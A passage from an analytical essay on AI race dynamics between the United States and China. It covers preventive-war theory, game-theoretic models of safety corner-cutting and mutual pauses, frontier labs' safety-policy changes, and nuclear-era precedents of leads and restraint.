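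Another assumption is that an attack would stop the rival permanently. A war might, but sabotaging a data centre may delay the rival by only a year or two, and it would then rebuild with better security and a grievance. The benefit of sabotage is therefore much smaller, but so are the downsides, and Mueller points out that when an attack has few downsides, there is little reason not to try it even if it will probably fail.

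First-strike advantages are another source of danger. In Fearon's analysis, no peaceful division can last if striking first, rather than being struck first, raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined war costs. With costs of 0.2 each, a 75% chance when striking first and a 30% chance when struck first would be enough, and a cyberweapon that disables the victim's defences might create such a gap. Powell treats this as another sudden shift in power, because a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every peaceful division. Even in July 1914, leaders did not reason that someone would attack whatever the diplomats agreed. He thinks that these advantages usually make war more likely by leaving fewer deals that both sides can accept.

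Of two other omissions, one could make an attack more likely and the other less likely. Powell observes that a state may fight because deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat, which matters in an arms race with no end in sight. AGI could also harm both countries through misuse or loss of control. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds such shared risks to a series of game models of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

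### What leaders believe about AGI

Mueller doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s, and he thinks economies and armed forces will then need more than a few years to absorb it. But he argues that decision-makers' beliefs about the pace of progress matter more for deterrence than the actual pace. Enthusiasts expect AGI to provide weapons that no one can defend against, protection from nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools to manipulate a rival's politics. A leader who believes just one of these claims could expect a drastic loss of power from a rival's system, even if that system mostly writes good software.

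Doubt can hold such a leader back. Patell and Guest write that a rival of the United States may be unsure whether AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage at all, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose Chinese leaders give the first a 50% chance, the second 50% if the first is true, and the third 50% if both are. The probability that all three are true is then 12.5%, below the model's 23% threshold for attack. If each figure rises to 70%, the result is 34%, and attack becomes the better choice in the model. Fairly modest changes of opinion on the three questions could therefore move a government across the threshold.

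This creates a dilemma for people who advise governments. In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) asks whether it is better to inform policymakers thoroughly about how powerful AI could change the world, or to say little and hope that the machines bring stability. Leaders who believe in powerful AI can prepare for it, but that belief also gives them a motive for preventive attack. Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential, but concedes that the US government has little influence here compared with companies that attract investment by promising a revolution.

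Beijing's beliefs about AGI are hard to establish. *When the world's at stake*, an article on the national security site War on the Rocks, finds little public evidence that the Chinese state regards an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat that calls for extreme measures. Few Chinese organisations talk as if they were racing to build AGI, though DeepSeek is an important exception. But this public silence is only weak evidence that Beijing is unworried. Chinese technologists have reason to play down AGI even if they expect it, because they know that the Communist Party sees it as a possible source of political instability. Beijing may also be pursuing AGI covertly.

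Mueller adds that China may be content to let American companies do the expensive pioneering, then copy the results and try to apply them better. In that case, a preventive attack would damage the research that Chinese spies hope to collect. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory, which would make an American lead less frightening.

### How likely is a preventive war?

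The most direct study of this question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash. They identify the variables that shape the pressure to attack preventively, apply them to three scenarios, and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Patell and Guest place this work at the low end of expert opinion on the risk, and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

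Mueller, who co-wrote an article with Burdette and others arguing that AI probably won't cause the next big war, gives several reasons. Great-power wars are the easiest kind to deter because they are so obviously destructive. Leaders tend to avoid knowingly taking large risks, and it isn't clear why deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI than in others. The American AI industry is also so large and varied that a few small strikes could not cripple it. An attack big enough to cripple it would be impossible to disguise and could bring nuclear or large-scale conventional retaliation. In the model, these reasons imply a small *p* and a large *c*.

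These are good reasons to doubt that a calm government would choose war, but they apply less well to a desperate one. Mueller himself mentions Japan in 1941, whose leaders launched a disastrous war because the alternative looked intolerable, and he finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing decisive defeat in the race to AGI would feel similarly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from Fearon's theory and reaches a gloomier conclusion, that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. The theory cannot settle this disagreement because nobody can measure the quantities it identifies as important, the expected loss of power and leaders' tolerance for risk.

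Burdette and Demelash find that preventive war looks more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one, although most discussion assumes that the state that is behind would attack out of fear. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks in general. A state that already has AGI may be stronger than it will ever be again, and it knows what it stands to lose, while a state that is behind can only guess.

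The ranking is the same under plausible assumptions. Suppose a state with AGI has an 80% chance of winning a war now at a cost of 0.1, with *F* still at 10. It has reason to attack if it expects that chance to fall by more than 0.03, compared with 0.07 in the original example. The leader is also the state most often asked to reassure others, so its promise not to exploit a lead must also rule out attacking rivals to stop them from catching up.

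### Which stage is most dangerous?

The danger therefore changes hands as AGI approaches. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides the process into four phases:

- both states are pursuing AGI;
- one state is on the cusp of it;
- one state has it and the other does not;
- both have it.

The executive summary's recommendations show the most concern about the approach to AGI and the period just after one state gets it, though the summary does not rank these phases by danger. Stokes wants the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, describes the proposal as a call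 to consider bombing Chinese data centres. Although American models are ahead, a Washington think tank is already planning for the possibility that the United States falls behind and fears China's lead.

According to the commitment argument, the follower is most likely to attack at the cusp, when it still has most of its strength but fears a large drop soon. Once the rival has AGI, the follower may have little to gain from fighting, and the leader is more tempted to attack. This fits Burdette and Demelash's ranking. The phase when both states have AGI should be calmer, unless one of them is still improving much faster.

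Stokes warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart, because the arrival of AGI might not be a single event or be visible from outside. He also argues that a state with AGI would not automatically become dominant, because it would still have to find tasks where AGI works well and costs less than the alternatives, and it would sometimes fail. Such delays would make the drop more gradual, but they would reduce the incentive to attack only if the follower expected them.

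### Does speed steady rivals or alarm them?

Two contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues draw opposite conclusions from this uncertainty. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the greatest danger is a long "pre-AGI zone" in which governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. Inspectors can count missiles, but progress in AI is hidden in data, code and private computing clusters, so governments assume the worst. The longer the zone lasts, the more chances they have to miscalculate. She would therefore move through it quickly, with enough openness that rivals can follow each other's progress from published tests, estimates of computing power and disclosures about models.

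Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival might see a blockade or sanctions. If rivals ran these simulations under shared protocols, their expectations might converge even while their interests differed.

Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, thinks speed itself will cause crises. Competitors in a hurry cut corners, and he already sees signs of this. Outside testers once had months with some new models but now typically get days or weeks, and the leading companies' policies let them relax safeguards if others do. When armed forces adopt AI under the same pressure, automated systems could escalate a clash before any human understands it, much as trading programs crashed the stock market within minutes in 2010.

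He also fears a deliberate attack. The Cold War rivals had many years to develop the idea of mutual deterrence, establish military contacts and agree on ways to build confidence. With AI, the strategic situation could change within weeks or months. A government that feared for its nuclear deterrent might then strike on incomplete information.

Their dispute largely matches Fearon's two explanations for war. Kreps is mainly concerned with misjudgement, and openness is a sensible remedy for that. But openness does not solve a commitment problem, which can cause war even when both sides fully agree about the balance of power. Published tests reduce the temptation to attack if they show that a rival is not about to surge ahead, but if they show that it is, they raise *q* and may push a worried government over the threshold. Powell makes a similar point about the 1930s, when Britain made concessions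 while unsure of Hitler's aims and became more willing to fight as it learned more about him.

Kreps's historical example also fits her argument poorly. She cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 as products of deep uncertainty. All of them came after the United States had built the bomb, so its arrival did not end the dangerous period. Rivals would also have the same reasons to feed false information into the shared simulations she hopes for as they have to mislead each other. Mueller expects decisions about war to be among the hardest things for AGI to predict, because they depend on so many factors and there are so few past cases to learn from.

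The dispute depends partly on when AGI is expected to arrive. Kreps, writing in September 2025, assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, or between 2040 and 2055. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people.

Forecasts from late 2026 span both views, but the trend is towards Brundage's. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil put his median estimate for full automation at 2040. Experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute in the spring gave a median that was later still, 2050, for AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical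 occupation, assuming it comes this century.

People inside the laboratories expect a shorter window than Kreps's. In a July 2026 letter described by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. They claimed that their companies are close to fully automating that research. Employees may overrate their own work, but METR's findings at Anthropic support them. Kreps's window is still possible, but it is now at the slow end of the range, and a government would be reckless to rely on it.

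A shorter timeline weakens her case for hurrying. Moving faster could remove a decade of ambiguity if AGI is 20 years away. If AGI is only two years away, moving faster could save months at most, and it would leave less time to build the openness her argument depends on. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment already put that openness in doubt. Governments also need time to prepare for a crisis. As Brundage notes, Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown them how dangerous a misunderstanding could be.

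## Does a rival's lead make a state take more risk or less?

A state that fears a rival's lead is more likely to speed up than to attack. It can speed up by skipping precautions, for instance by testing a new model for one week instead of ten. In this section, restraint means slower, more careful development. A rival's lead could push a state in either direction. A government that is far behind might see no point in hurrying, or it might take more risk because it feels it has nothing left to lose.

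### How a race eats into safety

Much of the theory builds on a simple model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

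A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't care who wins, while for a team with an *e* of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *L*, which the paper writes as Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *L*. Its payoff would then be just under *s* − *L*, the chance that its own AI works. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s* instead. Letting the leader win is at least as good when

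(1 − *e*) × *s* ≥ *s* − *L*

which simplifies to *s* ≤ *L*/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses

*s* = min(1, *L*/*e*)

The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. The table gives it for several leads and levels of enmity.

| Lead (*L*) | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
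| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Close races are the most dangerous because the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows without falling behind. If the teams are exactly level, any caution by one lets the other win, so both take none. The follower never wins in this version of the model, but its willingness to gamble is enough to make the leader reckless.

Safety and capability share units, so *L* is the lead as a fraction of the delay that full precautions would cause. If full precautions took two years and the leader was eight months ahead, *L* would be a third, and with *e* = 1 the chance of disaster would be 67%. If they took eight months, the leader could take them all without falling behind. Nobody knows which delay is closer to the truth for AGI.

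Quicker safety methods may not be as good as a longer lead, because people sometimes respond to better protection by taking more risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that this response can weaken or even reverse the benefit of making a technology safer if competitors had been holding back its riskiest versions.

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider mistaken beliefs about the lead, but their formula implies that a leader who underestimates its lead makes disaster more likely. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead but believes it is only 0.2 ahead chooses *s* = 0.2. This raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 80%, and the leader gains nothing, because it would have won anyway. Conflicting estimates of the American lead are dangerous for this reason. An official in Washington who believed the October report of a 3% gap would want to cut far more corners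 than one who believed the lead was nine months.

A leader can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate its lead. If it is 0.2 ahead but believes it is 0.6 ahead, it will choose *s* = 0.6. A follower that knows the true gap can then win with a safety level just under 0.4, and the chance of disaster is about 60%. The leader loses the race, but disaster is less likely than if it had judged its lead correctly. A leader that is unsure of its position therefore has a selfish reason to assume that its lead is small.

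### When knowledge of a rival raises the risk

It is natural to think that secrecy makes rivals assume the worst and that openness would calm them. The results of Armstrong and colleagues mostly point the other way. They let each team's capability be a random number between 0 and μ and average the danger over all the possible races. A high μ means that capability matters more than corner-cutting. For two teams with *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

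| μ | Teams know no one's capability, not even their own | Each team knows only its own | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A team that knows nothing about its position has little reason to cut safety, since doing so will probably not change who wins and will make its own victory more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak, but a weak team can win only when the other team is weak too. When both capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever the teams are close, however strong they are, and teams are close more often than they are both weak.

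These results depend on the assumption that the higher score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add it. In their model, a state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*))

The number *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with a margin of 0.2 wins 73% of the time if *m* is 5 and 98% if *m* is 20. As *m* rises without limit, the role of luck disappears and the leader's safety level approaches *L*/*e*, as in the older model.

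When states know each other's positions, they compete less if they are far apart but abandon precautions to get ahead if they are close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the calming effect is stronger as long as *m* is below about 6. Above that, public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy. When luck plays a large part, even close rivals gain little by abandoning precautions, so they stop doing it. A weak state that doesn't know how strong its rival is stops later, because it still expects to be behind.

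The paper gives historical examples of each effect. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, a public demonstration by a close rival, also made Washington rush. These cases show that both effects can occur, but they were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show which effect is more common. The paper's example of secrecy keeping a close race calm is South Africa's nuclear programme, but it isn't clear whom South Africa was racing.

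Decisiveness probably rises as a technology gets closer, because researchers learn which efforts will pay off. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore advise being open early and more guarded late. In an August 2023 version of their paper, they warned policymakers not to let hype about rapid progress push them into cutting corners, and noted that experts still thought transformative AI was decades away. Many forecasters have since moved their estimates much earlier. If AI is now in the late, decisive part of the race, then by their reasoning, publishing capabilities could make close rivals more reckless.

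Sarah Kreps proposes that rivals follow each other's progress through published tests. These tests would make the race safer if they showed a wide gap, but could make it more dangerous if they showed a narrow one. Openness about precautions, by contrast, could reduce the danger. In Armstrong's model, the leader cuts safety because of what the follower might do, so proof that the follower was being careful would let the leader be careful too.

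States take more risk in two extensions of the model. In the basic model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the loser also runs dangerous tests, each state takes on the whole disadvantage of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, so both become less careful. This version fits AI better, since laboratories in both countries already train and release powerful systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a state takes more risk when its rival cares less about disasters. They suggest that autocracies may care less, in which case a democracy would be less careful in a race with an autocracy than with another democracy.

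### Does self-interest require both sides to race?

Governments may have to choose between hurrying and holding back, whereas the teams in these models can fine-tune safety. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) analyse that choice for RAND in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two equal countries each pick a careful baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the careful country still has a chance *x* of being first, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

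A country that accelerates while the other is careful raises its expected prize by (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*). If this gain is more than *c*, the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither accelerated. If the gain is less than *c*, the game is a *coordination game*, in which each side wants to be careful as long as the other is.

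Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25. The temptation is then 0.25 × 8, or 2. The payoffs below are for one cost below 2 and one above it.

| Choices | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one accelerates | 7 for that country, 3 for the other | 5 for that country, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

When *c* is 1, a country gains by breaking away from mutual care, since it gets 7 instead of 6. When *c* is 3, it loses. But in both columns, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, because it gets 5 instead of 3 when *c* is 1, and 3 instead of 1 when *c* is 3. A single accelerating country imposes the whole of *c* on both, so the other can't reduce the danger by being careful alone.

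Abraham and colleagues also let the game continue until AGI arrives, with both countries earning something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If each country commits to one pace throughout, these earnings can support restraint even when *c* is only 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, both countries will stay careful as long as a careful country earns at least 0.11 more per round than it would by accelerating alone. The required difference rises to 1 if the chance is 50%, and to 9 if it is 90%. Steady profits are therefore a weaker reason for restraint when AGI is likely to arrive soon.

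Two countries might also each promise to be careful only as long as the other is, and to accelerate permanently after any violation. That threat can work if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and each side can see what the other is doing. But a country that cheats and reaches AGI in the same round escapes punishment.

Root is more pessimistic, partly because his states can sabotage each other. In his one-shot game, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Only the shared risks that he adds last could make cooperation possible. Unlike sabotaging a rival's data centres, releasing an uncontrollable AI may also hurt the state that does it, which gives a selfish government a reason to hold back. The two RAND papers differ on repeated play, which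 worsens competition in Root's models but can support restraint in those of Abraham and colleagues.

In the bleakest of these models, even an enormous shared danger makes no difference. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. Let a first strike succeed with probability π, cost *I* to carry out and bring damage *D* if it fails. It pays only if the prize is worth more than

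(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π

With π at 0.9 and *I* at 0, the prize has to exceed about 11 when *D* is 100 and about 111 when *D* is 1,000, so more destructive weapons make peace safer. In the AGI race, the paper assumes that the rival will go ahead anyway, so waiting does not lower the chance of catastrophe. *D* then does not affect the decision, however large it is. The paper also assumes that the loser will be completely dominated. Fearon's argument that well-hidden nuclear weapons would survive a rival's AGI is a good reason to doubt this assumption, at least for China and the United States.

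### A selfish case for pausing

Other writers think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* instead uses the *stag hunt*, a coordination game in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but each settles for a hare if unsure the other will cooperate. In that game, mutual restraint is stable once both sides expect it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. Two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium, but anyone can check the algebra. In the model, a state can pause, which makes its AI safe, or race, which gives its AI a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if that state wins. The 15% is based on surveys of AI researchers. Luck affects who wins, as in the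 model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

In their notation, a safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. If the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0. Defeat is therefore 1 worse than victory, and catastrophe is 1 + *C* worse, so defeat is 1/(1 + *C*) times as bad as catastrophe. Armstrong's *e* measures the same ratio. Despite their different notation, in both models a state has to weigh the fear of losing against the fear of disaster.

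The next table applies the formulas of Roussel and colleagues to a winner-takes-all race in which luck plays a fairly small role (σ = 0.1 in their notation). The percentages show how bad defeat is compared with catastrophe.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
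| 50% | above 39% | 10% to 39% | never | below 10% |
| 73% | above 26% | 19% to 26% | never | below 19% |
| 88% | above 43% | never | 22% to 43% | below 22% |

In this model, whether a lead makes the world safer depends on its size and on how bad both governments think defeat would be. If they think defeat would be 15% as bad as catastrophe, evenly matched states might race or pause, but both pause when one has a clear lead. If they think it would be 30% as bad, evenly matched states can still agree to pause, a moderate lead makes both race, and a large lead makes the leader cautious and the follower reckless.

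Pausing is easier when luck plays a larger role. Evenly matched states are certain to pause if defeat is less than 10% as bad as catastrophe, and doubling the measure of uncertainty raises that threshold to 32%. This agrees with the finding that less decisive races are safer.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a state that pauses while an equal rival races still has an 18% chance of winning. That seems high, given that the pausing state has supposedly stopped while its rival builds superintelligence. If a state were certain to win by racing while its rival paused, breaking a mutual pause would raise its chance of winning by 50 percentage points and create a 15% chance of catastrophe. Mutual pausing would then be stable only if defeat were less than 30% as bad as catastrophe. Worse, mutual racing would be stable however bad the catastrophe, because neither state could change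 the risk by pausing alone.

These models therefore differ mainly on whether one state's caution makes the world safer when its rival is reckless. It doesn't in the bleakest model or in Abraham and colleagues' game, but it does in Roussel and colleagues' model, because the careful state may still win. The answer probably depends on how far ahead the careful state is. A state that is well ahead can lower the risk by itself until its rival catches up, while one that is level or behind mostly can't and has to rely on an agreement.

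Beliefs about catastrophe matter just as much, and nobody has measured them well among the people who would decide. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking loss of control more seriously, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration signed by 28 countries, and the safety institutes that followed. These are signs of real concern. But founding an institute is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, so we can infer little from this evidence about what either Washington or Beijing would give up.

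### Leaders, close followers and distant followers

The leader's behaviour is the easiest to predict. A state that knows it has a comfortable lead and cares about avoiding disaster should use the extra time to take precautions. This holds in Armstrong's model and in the moratorium model, where the leader becomes more willing to pause as the gap grows. A leader becomes reckless when a rival is close behind, or when it wrongly believes that one is.

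In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues conclude that when rivals are highly hostile to each other, a close follower has the strongest reason to gamble, since cutting a few corners might be enough to win. The shared danger falls if the follower catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble. In Armstrong's model, the danger is greatest when the two are level. The results differ because Stafford and colleagues let states wait and learn how to use a technology safely. A state that is slightly behind may think that this is its last chance to win, but once it has drawn level it can wait a little.

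Theorists disagree most about how a distant follower behaves. In Armstrong's model, it gives up, because it would have to abandon so much safety that winning would not be worth it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly concludes that a follower with little capability will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Yet in the moratorium model, a follower with only a 12% chance of winning still races over a wide range of beliefs. Racing against a leader that has paused raises its chance to 38%, and its recklessness can cause a catastrophe only if it wins, so a lower chance of winning also means a lower risk of causing one. That reasoning fails if a losing state's experiments are also dangerous, as they might be with AI, because a distant follower that races would then add to the danger even if it never came close to winning.

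A follower could also offer not to compete in exchange for a share of the prize, and the gain from such a bargain is largest when the race is closest. In Armstrong's close race, with *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's expected payoff is only 0.2, because disaster is so likely, and the follower's is 0. If the follower agreed not to compete, the leader could choose complete safety and win a prize worth 1. It could give the follower 30% of that prize and still keep more than three times its expected payoff from racing.

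Emery-Xu and colleagues mention agreements to share technology with states that are too far behind to win, or to pay them, so that they don't race. These agreements face the commitment problem because the leader would have to share its gains after it had won. A deal that delivers benefits early, such as access to chips or current models, would be more believable, but it might also help the follower catch up, which a nervous leader would find hard to accept.

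China falls between the close and the distant follower, since it is only months behind in released AI models but has far less computing power. It could also copy the leader's discoveries, an option that most of these models of competition leave out. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that such a second-mover advantage would change their results. Being able to copy would make a rival's lead less frightening and reduce the reason to gamble, provided Beijing believed the leader would not use its lead to shut China out.

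### What the evidence shows

Experiments could test these predictions fairly directly. Researchers might tell some officials, chosen at random, that a rival is two months behind and tell the others that it is eighteen months behind, then ask each how many weeks of safety testing they would require before a release. Very little work of this kind exists, and simulated crises are a poor substitute because their organisers usually change many things besides the lead. The models described here rest on assumed payoffs, supported at most by historical examples and opinion polls. Researchers can use them to work out which conclusions follow from which assumptions, but not to predict how a frightened government would behave.

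The behaviour of AI companies is better documented. Some of it concerns only speed. Abraham and colleagues, for example, cite Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. Long hours may well lead to mistakes, but working them isn't the same as deciding to drop a safeguard. Miles Brundage describes shrinking time for outside testing, which is closer to what the models predict.

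Some companies' safety policies also take competitors' behavior into account. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its most capable models need. The revised policy lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar provision. These provisions apply when a rival is careless, so a company could use them even when it was ahead.

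Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This is the clearest case of a developer loosening a safety rule because of its competitors. Commercial pressure may also have played a part, and a company has an incentive to present a convenient change as a strategic necessity. The new policy still provided for a delay, but only if Anthropic's leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

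That condition closely resembles the leader's choice in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and it shows a problem with treating countries as single players. A company's nearest competitor is often in the same country. The United States could be nine months ahead of China while two American laboratories were level with each other, and neither laboratory would then feel that it had nine months to spend on precautions. A national lead gives a country time to be careful only if its government can get its own companies to use that time for precautions. More competitors increase the danger. In that model, with *e* and μ both at 1 and capabilities public, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

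## What the nuclear record shows about leads and restraint

No great powers have yet fought or nearly fought over AI, so analysts draw on the history of nuclear weapons. Since 1940, governments have several times faced a rival's real or imagined nuclear lead, and declassified records show what they believed and how wrong they were. For most of that history restraint meant not attacking, and limits on building the weapons came later and had much less effect.

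| Case | Believed to be ahead | Actually ahead | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Germany, 1942–45 | Germany, possibly | United States | The US built the bomb and carried on after learning that Germany had none |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | United States | United States, but for less time than it expected | No attack |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1957–61 | Soviet Union | United States | The US rushed to build missiles |
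| United States and China, 1961–64 | United States | United States | US officials studied strikes but launched none |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Israel | Israel bombed a reactor |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025–26 | Israel and the US | Israel and the US | They bombed nuclear sites in two wars |

### A race with one runner

German scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and refugee physicists urged Washington to build an atomic bomb before Hitler did. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl recount in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) that Hitler decided in June 1942 against an all-out effort. His armaments minister and his physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials for other weapons. America's Manhattan Project was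 only getting under way that summer. By 1944 it was consuming 0.4% of US GDP.

Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. Continuing the work once they knew more is harder to defend. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, soon left the project on grounds of conscience, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then officials wanted to use the bomb to end the war with Japan, and some also wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union. Belfield and Ruhl argue that better intelligence in 1942 could have reduced the need for the project. They may be right, but the intelligence that arrived in 1944 hardly slowed the work.

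### Four years of monopoly

Until August 1949 only the United States had the bomb. This is the closest precedent for one state having AGI while its rival does not. Some Americans wanted to use the advantage. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic country would destroy any unfriendly state's ability to make atomic weapons before that state became a threat. President Truman never adopted the idea. NSC-68, a major strategy paper of 1950, rejected preventive war as morally repugnant and unlikely to force a Soviet surrender.

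The military prospects of an attack were also poor. The United States had about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. In May 1949 a committee of officers examined a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40% without ending the war, and the Soviet army could meanwhile overrun much of Western Europe. So the United States lacked a decisive strategic advantage even when it was the only state with atomic bombs. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948 despite the American monopoly, and Truman responded with an airlift.

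American officials also thought they had plenty of time. On 20 September 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier, using a design that its spies had taken from the Manhattan Project. The mistake may have helped to keep the peace, since leaders who expect a monopoly to last have less reason to act before it ends. When Truman learned of the test he did not attack, but in January 1950 he ordered work on a hydrogen bomb, although the government's senior scientific advisers opposed it.

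### The missile gap

In August 1958, less than a year after Sputnik, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. In February 1960 it lowered the estimate to between 140 and 200 on launchers by mid-1961. Belfield and Ruhl quote the former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg, who put the actual number in 1961 at four, all at one site, against about 40 American missiles. The declassified estimate of September 1961 gives 10 to 25 launchers. Ellsberg's figure is probably closer to the truth, but on either count the United States was ahead and the 1958 forecast was at least 20 times too high.

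The Army and Navy had doubted the gap and given lower estimates, but their dissent had little influence. The Air Force, which stood to receive most of the new missiles, gave the highest estimate. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the American rush brought forward the age of long-range missiles, in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

The rush also continued after the mistake came to light. By 1967 the United States had installed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, far more than it needed to match the Soviet force of 1961. War on the Rocks cites three Cold War studies, including a classified RAND project by Fritz Ermarth and Thomas Wolfe, that examined whether the superpowers bought weapons in response to each other. All three began out of concern that the assumption that they did had badly distorted American policy. If budgets and rivalry between armed services drive a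 build-up, a correct estimate of the enemy's forces won't end it.

Telling the truth about the American lead was also dangerous. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said publicly that American nuclear forces were far superior to Soviet ones. Many historians think the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent missiles to Cuba the next year partly to narrow that gap quickly.

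### Why Washington let China build the bomb

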